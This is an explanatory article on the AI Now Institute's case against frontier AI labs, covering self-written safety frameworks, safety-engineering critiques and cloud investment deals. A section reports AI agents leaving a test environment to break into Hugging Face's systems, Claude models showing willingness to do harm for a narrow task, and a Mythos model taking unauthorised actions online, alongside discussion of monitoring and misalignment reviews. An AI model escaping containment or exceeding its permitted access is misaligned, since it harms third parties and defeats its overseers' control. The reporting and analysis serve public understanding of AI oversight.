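# The AI Now Institute's criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

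## What is the AI Now Institute, and what does it hold against the leading AI labs?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York that treats artificial intelligence chiefly as a question of corporate power. The companies it criticises include frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The institute's staff argue that these labs cannot credibly write and enforce their own safety rules, and that the labs extend the reach of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which dominated computing well before ChatGPT appeared.

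### Founders, funders and staff

The AI Now Institute grew out of a 2016 symposium on the social effects of AI, which the Obama White House and New York University's Information Law Institute helped to put on. By AI Now's account, 100 experts spent a day behind closed doors discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker then founded a permanent research centre at the university, which celebrated its launch on 15 November 2017. Both founders worked in the industry they planned to study. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led Google's Open Research Group, according to *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, an announcement from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon.

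Much of the institute's early recorded funding came from foundations. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the university $250,000 in October 2017 for a post at the institute researching AI and civil rights. Some money also came from industry. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile in a directory of advocacy groups run by a conservative think tank, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among the past funders, citing the institute's own website as of June 2024. The profile gives no sums or dates and gets the founding year wrong by a decade, so it is not reliable enough to use alone. The institute's current website offers only indirect support, mentioning corporate affiliations "past or present" without naming any. If the list is right, the institute received money from one of the three labs it later criticized, since Google had owned DeepMind from 2014.

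Since mid-2022 the institute has operated independently and taken no corporate donations. InfluenceWatch lists its 2024 supporters as the Open Society, Ford and Mozilla foundations, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, created the last two, and the right-of-centre *Daily Wire* has accused his grantees of using their influence to place staff in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. Foundation money does not make the institute's arguments wrong, but a reader who discounts what the labs say because of who pays them should probably discount what the institute says somewhat too.

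Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are the institute's co-executive directors. Kak joined AI Now in 2019, after working on policy at Mozilla. In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, brought in Kak, Myers West and Whittaker to advise on AI. The commission enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Kak and Myers West wrote the institute's 2025 flagship report with Kate Brennan, the senior director.

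Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist, has a different background, in safety-critical systems engineering. She previously worked for OpenAI on the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code, so she criticizes the labs' methods with first-hand experience of that work. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist, comments on the security failings of AI companies.

### The central argument

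The institute's case against the labs runs through several reports. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

1. Large models need enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run them.
2. A few firms control most of that compute, and also the channels through which AI products reach customers.
3. The labs therefore depend on those firms or belong to them.
4. So the rules that the labs write for themselves serve concentrated private power.

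Few people dispute the first step for frontier models. The AI Now Institute dates the present approach to about 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power, and the large technology companies moved quickly to hire the people who knew how to do this. The institute says it is "no coincidence" that this bigger-is-better approach suits the firms that own the data centres. That may be true, but the institute's own history also supports a simpler explanation, that firms pursued scale because it worked.

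On the second step, Myers West wrote in a piece for the Ford Foundation that a very small number of companies hold both data and computing power, which gives them economic and political power. The evidence about distribution is more mixed. When the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it, and the search company Perplexity was also interested. The AI Now Institute takes this as proof that start-ups cannot reach customers at scale without Big Tech's infrastructure. But OpenAI's offer doesn't clearly show that it needed a browser, since ChatGPT had already won hundreds of millions of users through its own website and app.

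The institute also points out how little the list of leading companies changed between 2023 and 2025. Its 2025 list is Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the 2023 challengers it had named, Stability AI and Inflection, are missing, which fits the argument. xAI fits it less well, because Elon Musk founded the company only in 2023.

"Depend on or belong to", in the third step, covers three rather different arrangements:

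- **Google DeepMind** belongs to Google outright. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. Google also designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and owns the products in which the models appear, an arrangement that economists call vertical integration: one company's control of several successive layers of an industry.
- **OpenAI** has a non-profit foundation in control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. After a reorganisation in October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of that company and the foundation about 26%.
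- **Anthropic** is also a public benefit corporation. Amazon and Google bought minority stakes in it, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported.

So the premise is true of Google DeepMind by definition. Whether it is true of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on what the cloud companies got in return for their money and computing power.

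The complaint about self-written rules holds even if the third premise fails, because a lab with no cloud partner would still have commercial reasons to write lenient rules for itself. The labs' dependence on cloud partners helps show who gains. The AI Now Institute argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

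### The rules in question

The institute mostly uses "rules" to mean voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety or testing that no law requires a company to keep. Two sets of these commitments matter most.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises at the White House. They undertook to:

- test models for dangerous flaws before release, partly with outside experts;
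- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft;
- let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on harms such as bias and the loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large social problems such as disease and climate change.

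The second set was more specific. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, again including all three labs or their owners, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its models, set thresholds above which it must act on a risk rather than accept it, and explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model it could not keep below them. Each company was to publish a document describing all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

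That document is a safety framework, a lab's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The three are broadly alike. Each lab names the capabilities that worry it most, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. It describes its tests and the results that would count as crossing a threshold. It also lists the safeguards it will apply if a model crosses one, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what the model will answer, and says who in the company decides. AI Now's objection starts from the fact that the company selling the model also sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it.

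### From ethics codes to "Artificial Power"

AI Now made a version of this complaint before any of these documents existed. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, observed that technology companies were publishing ethical principles "rarely backed by enforcement, oversight, or consequences for deviation". They also named a highly concentrated AI sector as one of several causes of what they called the accountability gap, but they focused mostly on facial recognition, workplace discrimination and automated decisions in government. They still thought companies might reform from within, and they wanted external ethics boards and ordinary employees on boards of directors.

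By April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the institute was framing its other concerns around the concentration of power. In *Confronting Tech Power*, its 2023 survey of the field, Kak and Myers West described the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry as among the hardest problems of the time. InfluenceWatch summarises their strategy in four parts. Companies should have to show that their products do no harm, instead of leaving the public to show that they do. Policymakers should join up separate fields of regulation, watch for rules that the industry has captured, and work with movements outside the legislature. The specific proposals included limits on data collection, firmer use of competition law, and something stronger than audits. An article that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage gives the central warning that, without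 action from regulators, the boom in generative AI would concentrate Big Tech's power even further.

In *Artificial Power* (June 2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West widened the charge from market power to the use of AI on people who have no say in it, in hiring, welfare, immigration enforcement and the workplace. They wrote for organisers as much as for regulators, and they no longer hoped for reform from within. They proposed a "zero trust" agenda, which starts from the view that trust in AI firms' benevolence is not a credible option. It calls for bright-line bans on the most harmful uses and an end to companies "grading their own homework". They also proposed worker organising, which the AI Now Institute calls the clearest path to protection.

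*Artificial Power*, the institute's 2025 report, acknowledges a tension in its argument. It describes an industry powerful enough to remake the state, but also a bubble with no profitable uses to speak of, in existence "or even on the horizon." The title refers to both the companies' real power and the extent to which that power is inflated and open to disruption. The financial part of the argument now needs revising. The report cited Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation as a sign of excess, but in November 2026 the market valued the company at about twenty-one times that figure. The higher valuation doesn't show that Anthropic is profitable or rule out a bubble, since bubbles grow before they burst, but investors plainly did not share the report's view.

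The report's best-known idea is probably the "AGI mythology". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could match or exceed human reasoning in most areas. Brennan and colleagues call the appeal to AGI the "argument to end all arguments". They argue that the term reduces many separate technical questions to a single future, which the companies present as close and unavoidable, and which favours those who claim to be building it. If people believe that a machine that will transform medicine and the economy is a few years off, objections about electricity, jobs or monopoly seem minor, and any regulation that causes delay seems reckless.

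Companies can use the promise of AGI to deflect scrutiny whether or not the promise is true. But AI Now's argument also suggests that AGI is a myth in the sense that it is not really in prospect, and that suggestion has held up badly. In November 2026 Hashim and colleagues described evidence from both Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was speeding up the companies' own research, and growing concern that they were close to recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. However, AI Now states that its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well", and the four steps above do not depend on the technology being weak and are arguably more forceful if it is strong.

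### How this differs from the fear of extinction

Other critics distrust the same labs because they think advanced AI might kill everyone. New Humanist traces this fear to two ideas. One is misalignment, the possibility that a superintelligent system's goals diverge from ours. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that such a system would seek resources and remove obstacles whatever its goal, and humans could be both resources and obstacles. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and technology leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The lab heads' support makes the warning less convincing to people who already suspect the labs of exaggerating what their products can do.

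AI Now's staff accept that AI is dangerous but dispute which dangers have evidence behind them. The AI Now Institute's *Press* page for autumn 2026 records Khlaaf separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and Brennan steering a discussion of AI rules away from "abstract risk" towards harms that companies are causing now. Commenting on AI systems that had behaved in unauthorised ways, Milanov called this a failure to apply standard cybersecurity protocols, for which the companies are responsible. People who fear extinction tend to see such behaviour as an early sign of machines slipping out of control.

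AI Now thinks the danger of AI comes mostly from who owns it, so even a perfectly obedient model would be a problem in the hands of a monopolist. People who fear extinction think the danger comes from the model itself, which a publicly owned lab could lose control of just as a private one could. The two sides therefore want different remedies. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. AI Now wants worker power, bright-line rules and the break-up of large companies. Someone worried about extinction might ask whether breaking them up would add competitors and speed up the race.

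The two camps can still want the same law. Hashim and colleagues reported that the safety proposals California unveiled in November 2026 included both emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. The shutdowns mainly address the fear of losing control of AI. The monitors would also partly address AI Now's complaint that companies assess their own work, provided they applied proper standards. Khlaaf thinks such standards already exist in the established field of risk assessment, which has its own methods.

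## Why does AI Now reject the labs' safety promises and frameworks?

AI Now's staff at first welcomed some of the labs' safety promises. In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, and Amba Kak was one of three people from civil society who took part. According to the AI Now Institute, she praised the companies' commitments to test models before release, but warned that the world was "at risk of further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". AI Now's opposition has since grown stronger. It is partly political, about who gets to judge the risks, and partly about engineering, whether the labs' methods could show that a model is safe even if everyone trusted the people applying them.

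### A substitute for law

AI Now's political objection starts from the labs' conflict of interest. In September 2026 *The Intercept* reported on Pentagon contracts under which AI companies would forecast the dangers of their own future products. Khlaaf said, in remarks that AI Now reproduces, that independent assessment would serve the public better than the companies' word. Few people would deny that the conflict exists, but AI Now's claim that voluntary schemes also delay legislation is more contentious.

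AI Now made that claim most bluntly in May 2024, when a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy after nine closed-door "insight forums". Kak and Myers West said that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic", because the Senate already had plenty of evidence and ideas but spent its time on a process that industry dominated. They called the roadmap's proposals "no substitute for enforceable law" and repeated AI Now's demand that the burden of proof fall on companies. Their criticism was about the forums' effect, and they did not show that anyone designed the forums to waste time.

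A year later, AI Now's concern had shifted from too little law to weak law. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which it later dropped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) welcomed his opposition and agreed that companies should disclose more. But they argued that a federal law that required only disclosure and barred states from requiring more would be as harmful as no law, because it would make business as usual look regulated.

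AI Now had in mind the precedent of a facial recognition law that Washington state passed with Microsoft's support. The law offered optional audits, where many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use. The institute also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against part of a California safety bill fifteen months later.

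The warning looks fairly accurate in hindsight. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and it leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have displaced. Mowshowitz is a blogger who worries far more about losing control of AI than about monopoly, so this is agreement from outside AI Now's camp. In a reply that Mowshowitz prints, Amodei said Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. So labs do not always hold legislation back. But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, a kind that Brennan and her co-authors call necessary but far from enough.

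### Have the companies kept their word?

A voluntary system could still work if companies did what they promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 signatories had kept the eight commitments of 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

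The average score was 52%. OpenAI and Anthropic each got 83.3%, Google got 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The companies AI Now criticises most scored near the top, which on its face helps the labs more than it helps AI Now. But Wang and colleagues could measure only what companies disclosed, so a company that protects its weights well without saying so scores the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. The scoring was also generous in places, because a company earned the point for a constructive step even if it was doing something contrary elsewhere. The main design flaw Wang and colleagues identified was that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies did what they had said they would, which is close to AI Now's own complaint.

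The record since then is worse. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers found that the safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, cautioned that several panel members share the Future of Life Institute's concern about catastrophic risk. The grades are best read as informed opinion. The findings about who can overrule whom are easier to check and matter more to AI Now's argument.

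Anthropic weakened the case for self-regulation in February 2026, when it issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided promises to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. A promise to stop barely constrains a lab until its models come near the danger level, and the companies rewrote theirs while capabilities were rising fast.

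Amodei's defence of the change is reasonable, but it also supports much of AI Now's argument. He calls the change necessary flexibility and argues that a careful company has far more influence over the industry if it stays at the frontier. A lab that stops alone may lose the lead to whichever rival cares least about safety, though labs have since said they would slow down together under certain conditions. If competition makes a promise too hard for even a willing company to keep, someone outside the company has to enforce it.

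### The engineering objection

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that even a lab that fully followed its framework would not have shown that its models are safe. The paper is about the military use of AI, but its argument covers the frameworks in general. It accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing terms from safety engineering and weakening their meanings.

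Khlaaf and Myers West first address who should set the risk thresholds. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that engineers can estimate how likely and how bad a harm is, but society has to decide how much harm it will tolerate in return for the benefits. Arithmetic can't settle that decision. For example, one person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day lose in total, yet someone who values individual welfare will count the first as worse. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a lab that picks its own threshold is making a decision that belongs to the public and its representatives.

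An engineer, Starr, recommended the limit that the paper uses as its own example of a threshold, a maximum for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, even if others had to adopt it. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on such limits can take years or decades. The labs can fairly ask what they should do in the meantime, and a threshold without a public mandate may well be better than none.

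A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers cannot list the hazards or say how often a failure would be tolerable until they know what the system will be used for. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no regulator has a standard test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a language model might be adequate for summarising meetings but unacceptable for choosing military targets.

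Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework they examined misuses safety cases in two ways. First, DeepMind wrote that it would set a robustness target on the basis of a safety case. They say the target has to be set first, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. Otherwise, the same document is used both to set the standard and to show that the system meets it. Second, DeepMind listed safety cases among its mitigations, the measures that reduce risk. A safety case is the work of finding the hazards and showing that the mitigations are enough, which does not reduce risk by itself.

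DeepMind could answer the complaint about mitigations by rewording a paragraph. The complaint about targets is more serious because DeepMind had no public threshold to use. The company has since extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally, but the *AI Safety Index* reviewers still asked it for measurable thresholds.

Khlaaf and Myers West find the labs' safety claims too vague to test. One claim is that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", with no definition of catastrophe and no probability. For contrast, they include the Safety Integrity Levels, a scale engineers use to grade how dependable a protective function must be. One such function is shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high.

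| Safety Integrity Level | How often the function works | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 99.99% | 0.001% to 0.01% | 100,000 to 10,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10,000 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 1% | 1,000 to 100 |
| 1 | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | 100 to 10 |

A hypothetical filter that fails to block 2% of dangerous requests would be at level 1. Level 4 allows a failure rate of at most 0.01%, so the filter would have to fail at least 200 times less often to reach it. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, it could miss at most one instead of 200. Testers who relied on trials alone would need about 30,000 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

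The labs' usual capability tests do not produce such numbers. They measure what a model can do, often on generic tasks, whereas a safety engineer wants to know how often a particular system will cause harm in use. Khlaaf and Myers West point to armed forces that use general models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although the models are known to be poor at Arabic. A model's score on puzzles does not show how often it will mistranslate those messages.

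Red-teaming has a similar problem. In cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which the developer then tries to prevent. This finds some failures but doesn't measure how often the remaining ones occur, and outsiders have repeatedly got round the resulting safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be constructive when combined with systematic hazard analysis, an approach Khlaaf and colleagues took with code-writing models in 2022.

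An obvious objection is that a general-purpose model has no single setting to certify, since the same system drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions. Khlaaf and Myers West would assess each use separately, or each deployment against a range of thresholds. That seems right where an identifiable organisation, such as a hospital or an army, uses the model. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade in the index, made a similar point in its own defence, telling Axios that businesses using its open models can build in the controls "their context requires".

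It works less well for a stranger who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a weapon. That person keeps trying until a request gets through, whereas a failure rate is based on requests sent at random. It also doesn't cover a model that does damage inside the lab before deployment. In both cases, the model's capabilities are a large part of what anyone can measure in advance, so the labs have good reason to test them, but less reason to say the results demonstrate safety.

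### Was Mythos a marketing exercise?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, Khlaaf noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. She also said the limited release prevented independent experts from checking the claims, and later called the announcement "a marketing post".

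One independent body, the British government's AI Security Institute, did get access, and tested the model on hacking exercises and a simulated attack on a company network. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports success on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The testers could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, because their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

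A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. This is evidence against Mythos being unique, but hardly evidence that it is harmless, since two companies might simply have had such a model.

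Khlaaf was right that the announcement left out information that any buyer of a security tool would want. The British tests did not provide it, because they compared Mythos with other AI models and did not measure false alarms. But they undercut the suggestion that there was little behind the publicity. They also show a strength of capability tests, since ten attempts are enough to prove that a model can carry out an attack, while proving that a safeguard almost never fails could take tens of thousands. The 2025 paper's case against capability tests is therefore much stronger against using them to declare a model safe than against using them to detect danger.

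### Bad security or bad behaviour?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, left the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many headlines said the machines had gone rogue, but according to the AI Now Institute's press list, Khlaaf called this the wrong story. She said that such test environments are "notoriously insecure", that OpenAI had given the agents "a task with poor parameters", and that neither company had published enough about its security for outsiders to judge how serious the break-in was. Earlier that month, AI Now had reported from its own tests that AI agents meant to catch malicious code can create security risks themselves.

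Much of this is persuasive. A company that lets a test spill into someone else's network has failed at ordinary security, and calling the software rogue can make the company look like a bystander. But Anthropic disclosed similar incidents with its Claude models on 30 July, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, later put the number of incidents at four. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, so the behaviour appears to be rare.

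One further case is hard to fit into AI Now's reading. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave another Claude model, Mythos 5, internet access for a test, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

AI Now stresses bad security to hold companies responsible, but this interpretation can also suit them, and Anthropic used it to reassure legislators. Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress it later walked back, described its incidents as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

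The two explanations are compatible, since poor security made it possible for the agents to get out and their own behaviour led them to do it. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed as speculative the worry that models might act against their developers' intentions. These incidents make it much harder to call such behaviour speculative, though whether a break-in could lead to a catastrophe is still a matter of argument.

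### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to show that misbehaviour by its models is unlikely to end in catastrophe. It is structured more like a safety case than the frameworks that Khlaaf and Myers West criticised, with eight numbered claims about misalignment, the evidence for them and a list of limitations. Yet its main claims use words such as "low" and "very unlikely" where a safety engineer would want a failure rate, and Anthropic itself decides what level of risk is low enough. One section includes Claude's review of the assessment.

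Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

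AI Now can cite much of this to support its view that companies should not assess themselves. Its opponents can point out that outside experts agreed with the company's conclusion and treated misalignment as a risk that can be studied. Those experts were persuaded by evidence about capabilities, which Khlaaf and Myers West say cannot establish safety. That evidence did help establish safety for now, but an argument that a model is too weak to do great harm will stop holding as models improve.

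The arrangement was also less independent than an inspection. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, although it redacted nothing. In November it did redact parts of a METR study of how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers.

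METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written that threshold itself and had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A government inspector might keep the same trade secrets confidential, but the inspected company would not normally make the final decision on which evidence the public could see.

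## Why does AI Now object to the labs' deals with cloud companies?

AI Now objects that OpenAI and Anthropic buy compute from cloud companies that also invest in them and build competing models. Merger law mostly doesn't cover these deals because they aren't takeovers, but AI Now's staff think the deals give the cloud companies much of what a takeover would.

### How the money moves

In a cloud partnership, a cloud company gives a lab money and compute in return for some mix of equity, revenue, cloud spending and access to models. In its first deal with Anthropic, for example, Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion the following March, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the deal was a merger. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over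 five years, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

So Amazon could expect the whole $4 billion back as revenue, a pattern the FTC's staff call "circular spending". It also got notes that could convert into non-voting shares, the right to offer Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers, and a leading lab's help in developing its chips. Amazon did have to buy and run the machines, so not all of the revenue was profit. But the arrangement limits what an investor can lose. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

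An investor can gain influence at each step without buying the lab:

1. A lab that will soon need more money has reason to please its largest investor, even one without a vote. Some investors also have a right to be consulted on important decisions.
2. The cloud company controls how much compute arrives and when. Leaving is slow, partly because software written for one company's chips may not run on another's. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in July 2019, and its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later.
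3. The investor gets the lab's models, and sometimes a say in how the lab sells them. At least one contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it.
4. The investor learns things that its competitors don't know. At least one cloud company received weekly data on its partner's revenue.

All three cloud companies develop their own models, so they could use what they learn from a partner to compete with it. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, in which cloud credits steer start-ups and academics towards building on Big Tech's models.

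### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

Kak, Myers West and Whittaker made the case against these deals most sharply in *MIT Technology Review* on 5 December 2023, in an article that The Nation (2023) discussed two weeks later. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow. On 21 November OpenAI said that he was coming back. The three authors wrote that Microsoft had "exerted its quiet but firm dominance" over OpenAI, and concluded that "those with the money make the rules", according to the text reproduced in AIPressRoom's *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*.

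The CMA opened an inquiry three days after the article appeared, and later read both companies' internal documents. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives a more complicated account. OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman and gave it less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then had little direct contact with the board, and its views on the new directors were not decisive. But Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

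That falls well short of ownership, but Microsoft still had great power over OpenAI. OpenAI employees' threat to leave together was credible because another company had the money, the compute and the rights to carry on their work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made much the same point that week in an interview quoted by the FTC's staff: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The article was right that Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI, but wrong to treat that leverage as control.

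The CMA also found that Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI in ordinary business. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. A deal with Apple did go ahead, apparently because Microsoft was content with it. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it. In September 2024 OpenAI told the CMA more about Microsoft's position in "five critical inputs", most of which are redacted in the published decision, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. By then OpenAI was negotiating for better terms, so it had a motive to stress its dependence.

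### Who profits either way

In chapter 2 of *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute argues that the big cloud companies gain from the labs' growth regardless of who controls the labs, which the chapter sums up as "the house always wins". Every answer from ChatGPT uses computing time, and somebody pays a cloud company for it. While chips are scarce, the cloud companies control the supply. If models become cheap, Microsoft and Google still own the office software and search pages through which people use them.

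The best evidence for this came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently cost far less to train. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors evidently thought that cheaper models would help firms that had customers and data centres.

However, the theory is hard to test because it says the same companies win under both scarcity and plenty. It could still prove wrong if the cloud companies built far more than anyone wanted to rent, but the chapter argues that they would then repurpose the buildings or leave the public with part of the bill. The chapter also wrongly called it "an unlikely prospect" that OpenAI, a large cloud customer, would make money from ChatGPT's users. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to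 the *Wall Street Journal*.

In AI Now's view, new cloud companies haven't done much to free developers from relying on a few firms. When CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, sold shares in 2025, it turned out to be heavily in debt and almost entirely dependent on large customers such as Microsoft. "There really isn't a path out of it," Myers West told a reporter about developers' reliance, in remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduces.

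### What the competition authorities found

The FTC had the widest access to information about the deals. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents, and its staff published their findings a year later. The British decisions give more detail on the governance terms.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
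|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly reported investment by January 2025 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Reported cloud spending in return | "billions" | at least $4 billion | at least $3 billion |
| Formal rights | No board seat; an observer from December 2023 to July 2024 | Non-voting shares; right to be consulted | Non-voting shares; no board seat; right to be consulted |
| Exclusive supplier of compute? | Yes, until January 2025 | No | No |
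| CMA's view of influence | High, but short of control | Not decided | Not material |

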